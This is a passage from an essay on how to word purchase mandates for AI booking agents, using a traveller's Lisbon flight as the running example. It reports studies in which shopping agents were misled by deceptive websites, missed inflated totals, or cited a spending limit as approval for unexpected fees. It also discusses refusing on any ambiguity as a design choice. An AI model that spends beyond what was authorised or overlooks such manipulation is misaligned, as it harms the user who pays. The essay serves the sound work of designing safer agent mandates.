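Anyone who relies on the receipt fetches the mapping document, checks its hash and works out the decision again. If the results differ, or the document is missing, the agent must halt. In the draft's first mapping, a claim supported with high confidence still leads to "halt" if nobody has tried to undermine it. Publishers may not change the rules in a published mapping document. They must issue new rules under a new identifier, so people can still check an old receipt against the rules that applied when the service issued it.

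The same method would let Ana's bank check in September which definition of "direct" applied in April. But it establishes only which rules applied. In Krausz's design, the verdict and the confidence come from the checking service, and recomputing the decision doesn't show that they are right. A glossary would likewise establish the meaning of "direct" without showing that the airline had described its flight correctly.

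A hash also can't restore a lost document, so someone has to keep a copy. Ana won't read a glossary before booking a flight. If the glossary defined "direct" in the trade sense, that would surprise her, and a court might interpret the definition against the company or refuse to apply it. Definitions referenced by hash are more useful to businesses that sign many mandates under the same terms.

### Examples of allowed and forbidden purchases

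A person who can't define "cheap" can often classify particular fares. Suppose Ana signs two examples along with her sentence: a direct return ticket for 270 dollars is cheap, and the same ticket for 310 isn't. A sensible reader will also accept 240 and reject 350. Fares in the relevant week run from 210 to 395 dollars, so the examples shrink the range in which people can reasonably disagree from at most 185 dollars to 40.

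Signed examples work well for price because everyone agrees that, other things being equal, a lower price is better. They work less well when a purchase has several features. If Ana accepts 270 dollars for a flight at noon, she hasn't said whether she would accept 250 for one at five in the morning, and covering every combination would take many examples. Examples are more useful for ruling out mistakes the agent is likely to make. "Not allowed: a 230-dollar flight with a change in Madrid" prevents the agent from treating "direct" as only a preference.

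The mandate should also state that the examples are illustrations. Otherwise, someone could argue that Ana had forbidden only the flights she listed. If the agent proposes the examples, it has some control over the result, since it can leave out the Sunday flight it plans to book.

### The earlier conversation

Ana named her conference in a chat that nobody signed. If the mandate included a hash of the chat, neither she nor the company could misquote it later. The mandate would stay short, and the airline wouldn't see the conversation.

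If the signature covers a single hash of the whole chat, proving one sentence requires disclosing all of it, because the hash can only be checked against the complete text. The software could instead hash each message separately, as in selective disclosure, so Ana could reveal her message about the conference without revealing the one about her surgery. But the other side should be able to ask for the neighbouring messages, since "Sunday is fine" means something different if the next message is "Sorry, I meant Saturday".

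A chat is also harder to interpret than a mandate, because people think aloud, change their minds and agree to suggestions without much thought. Signing the transcript preserves all of this but doesn't identify which remarks count as instructions. It is simpler to copy a fact such as the conference's name into the mandate. The hash is more valuable as a backup for details nobody realised were important at the time.

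### The model that interprets the text

If the agent and the bank get different answers about a fare because they use different models, the mandate could name the model to use. Naming the model isn't enough on its own, because the system prompt, the settings and the question also affect the answer. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested how shopping agents respond to manipulative websites. With a pop-up that promised 90% off, GPT-4o had a failure rate of 0.53 under one prompt and 0.06 under another.

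With all these details fixed, an adjudicator could rerun the model and expect nearly the same answer, but only until the provider retires it. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the parties could sign a hash of the files and keep a copy. That would solve the retirement problem, but somebody would have to store and run a large model to settle a few disputed tickets.

A copy also preserves the model's mistakes. In the same tests, GPT-5.1 consistently avoided the pop-ups and banners, but it never detected the change when the website inflated the total price to 1.2 times the original. If Ana's mandate named that model, she could be charged 360 dollars for a 300-dollar flight, still within her limit. An adjudicator who reran the model would probably get another approval, but that would show only that the error was repeatable.

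Naming a model is therefore reasonable if its answer counts as evidence and a person can overrule it. Making the answer conclusive is a bad idea, especially about matters that ordinary code can check, such as whether a total has changed.

### A rule for unclear cases

A mandate can also specify what the agent should do when it isn't sure what the text allows. Armesto and Kolb include such a rule in their *typed intent object*, a record with separate sections for the meaning of a request, the permitted sources of information, the method and the authority to act. In their example of rebooking a business trip, an "ambiguity policy" requires the agent to ask for the meeting time if it is missing. The agent may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It must refer international trips and larger increases to a person.

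Armesto and Kolb also describe a version for agents that can only estimate whether an action meets all the conditions. The agent acts if the probability is above a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. Ana might require 70% for a refundable ticket and 95% for a non-refundable one. If the agent thought there was an 80% chance that she would consider a 290-dollar fare cheap, it would buy a refundable ticket at that price but ask her before buying a non-refundable one. This depends on the agent's estimates being accurate, and Armesto and Kolb haven't tested the proposal.

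The rule needs to be explicit because agents that notice the same problem can respond differently. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on fraudulent websites. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Among the agents that expressed concern and were deceived anyway, 317 of 354 cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that avoided the fraud often reasoned that the same request did not authorise the website's terms. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 23% of the episodes involving payments, but in less than 1% of those involving passwords, card details or access to a wallet. A signed rule that a price limit doesn't authorise unexpected fees would at least have left agents no basis for treating the limit as approval.

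The obvious choices are to ask, to refuse or to take the narrower reading. Under Krausz's draft, any ambiguity leads to refusal. That is sensible when a wrong action could do serious harm, but it might make Ana miss her conference. The narrower reading works for "by the weekend", because a Friday flight satisfies both senses. It doesn't work for "the conference" if two events are in different weeks, because neither reading is narrower and no flight suits both. For "cheap", the narrowest reading might exclude everything except the lowest fare.

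Asking is best if Ana can answer in time and the questions are rare. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a practical version in which the agent looks for ambiguities after reading a plan it intends to carry out. It asks about an unresolved choice only if the choice has important consequences, and it delays only the work that depends on the answer. Ana's agent could keep watching fares while she decides about a bag. The agent can also ask many of its questions before Ana signs. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two wanted them all in one interruption.

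Saving questions for a single moment has limits, though. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that seven of eight participants were dissatisfied with an agent that asked for confirmation only at the end of a task. By then, correcting an early mistake could mean going back through the whole history and redoing the work. For Ana, the important moments are before she signs and before the agent pays for something it can't cancel.

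A rule of this kind doesn't help if the agent never notices that a case is unclear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the record already contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The rule should therefore also apply after events that software can detect without judgement, such as a checkout total that differs from the advertised fare.

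### A named adjudicator

The mandate could name an arbitrator or a consumer ombudsman to make the final decision on what it means. It could also specify how the adjudicator should decide, for example by applying the ordinary meaning of the words on the day of signing. These terms make the decision more predictable only if the adjudicator publishes decisions that later users can consult.

The choice binds only those who agreed to it. If Ana and the company name an arbitrator but the airline doesn't accept the clause, the airline can still take its claim to court. An arbitrator's fee can also easily exceed the price of the ticket. A company that handles thousands of bookings could spread the cost over all of them, but if it also chose and paid the adjudicator, its customers would have reason to doubt the decisions.

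### Agreement among several readers

A mandate could require several models to approve a purchase. Suppose three models each wrongly refuse 5% of valid purchases, and their errors are independent. All three approve a valid purchase with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the requirement blocks about 14% of the purchases Ana wanted.

In return, she gets much better protection against purchases she didn't want. If each model wrongly accepts 5% of invalid purchases and their errors are independent, all three do so with probability 0.05³, about 1 in 8,000.

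That second figure depends heavily on independence. In Arbel and Hoffman's tests on contracts, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the three models behave as one reader 54% of the time and independently the rest of the time. All three then wrongly accept an invalid purchase with probability

0.54 × 0.05 + 0.46 × 0.05³ ≈ 2.7%.

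This is over 200 times the rate for independent models, and only a little better than half the error rate of a single model. The table also includes a rule that requires only two approvals out of three.

| Rule | Valid purchases refused, independent errors | Invalid purchases accepted, independent errors | Valid purchases refused, shared errors | Invalid purchases accepted, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
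| One model | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% | 9.3% | 2.7% |

When the models share errors, requiring all three to approve blocks three times as many valid purchases as the majority rule does. It barely improves protection, because the extra models can stop a wrong purchase only if at least one of them avoids the mistake. If all three overlook a total that has risen by a fifth, their agreement doesn't protect Ana. A dishonest seller can also look for wording that misleads all three.

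These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for purchases like Ana's. In *ScamWorld*, models made opposite decisions on 105 tasks, and a rule requiring them to agree would have stopped the agent on those tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also found that independent judges were among the controls that reached most of the failures it examined. Readers that work in different ways are less likely to share errors, so using one model, a program that recalculates the total and a question to Ana may be better than using three models.

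The arithmetic also assumes that every purchase is either valid or invalid. When a fare is borderline, the models can disagree without any of them being wrong, and their disagreement is a good reason to ask Ana. If disagreement leads to a question instead of a refusal, the 14% becomes the rate of extra questions, most of which she can answer in a few seconds.

### Ana's mandate, rewritten

Ana's trip justifies only some of these additions. Her new mandate might read:

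- conference: full name of the event, Lisbon, 12 to 14 May
- outward flight: scheduled to land in Lisbon on 11 May
- return flight: scheduled to leave Lisbon after 15:00 on 14 May and to land at my home airport by 10:00 on 15 May, local time
- stops: none in either direction
- airlines: the two named airlines
- maximum total: 400 dollars, including all fees and one checked bag
- without asking me: only refundable tickets with a total of up to 250 dollars
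- last day for buying: 10 May
- my own words: "Book a cheap direct flight to Lisbon for the conference, and get me back by the weekend."
- which part prevails: the fields settle what my words leave unclear, but ask me if no fair reading of my words fits a field
- example of a forbidden purchase: 230 dollars with a change in Madrid
- unclear cases: ask me, also if the event changes or the total differs from the advertised fare; if I haven't answered when the offer expires, don't buy
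- disputes: a named consumer ombudsman, applying the ordinary meaning of the words on the day of signing

The Friday evening and Saturday morning flights now comply, and the Sunday and Tuesday flights don't. The agent no longer has to decide whether the 290-dollar fare is "cheap", because it has to ask Ana. Cheap tickets are usually non-refundable, so the agent will probably have to contact her at least once, as she requested in the chat.

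The mandate doesn't name a model because most of its conditions no longer need one to interpret them. It also leaves out the chat, since its text already contains the important facts. A glossary would add little now that "stops: none" replaces "direct". With current formats, an airline's software would still check only some of the fields, and the rest would bind the company that runs the agent.

The new version is much longer than Ana's original sentence. At the speed of the careful voters, checking thirteen lines would take one to two and a half minutes, and these lines are more complicated than a candidate's name. The agent should fill in what it can from Ana's answers and draw her attention to the lines she is most likely to care about, such as the return time and the total.

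### Whether more text can settle the meaning

One could object that every addition is more text, which also needs interpretation. Kripke's argument about "plus" shows that this process has no natural end. Armesto and Kolb accept a similar point about their own proposal, which they say moves ambiguity to where people can inspect it but doesn't eliminate it.

Additions can also introduce inconsistencies. Krausz's draft lists the permitted results of a check twice, once with seven entries and once with six. The shorter list omits the result for a well-supported claim that nobody has tried to undermine, so a strict reader could call a receipt with that result invalid. This makes no difference here, because an invalid receipt and that result both lead to a halt. A similar inconsistency in Ana's mandate could matter more if, for instance, one line required a bag and another forbade extra fees.

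But the objection doesn't show that additions are useless, because Ana only needs readers to agree about the flights that are likely to come up, and that doesn't require a text nobody could misread. Armesto and Kolb propose a measure of how much a set of authorised actions changes when someone makes a small change to the text. The same calculation can compare how two readers interpret the same text. It divides the number of actions that only one reader allows by the number that at least one allows, and subtracts the result from 1.

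Suppose one reader takes "by the weekend" to allow only the Friday flight, while another allows Friday, Saturday and Sunday. They disagree about two of the three flights, so the score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. With the rewritten mandate, both allow Friday and Saturday, and the score is 1. A company could run this test on real offers and keep an addition only if it raised the score enough to justify the extra reading.

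Some cases will remain disputed. If the organisers move the last day of the conference online, readers may disagree about whether the event has "changed" and whether Ana still wants to stay until Friday afternoon. The rule for unclear cases doesn't answer either question, but it requires the agent to ask her before buying the ticket.
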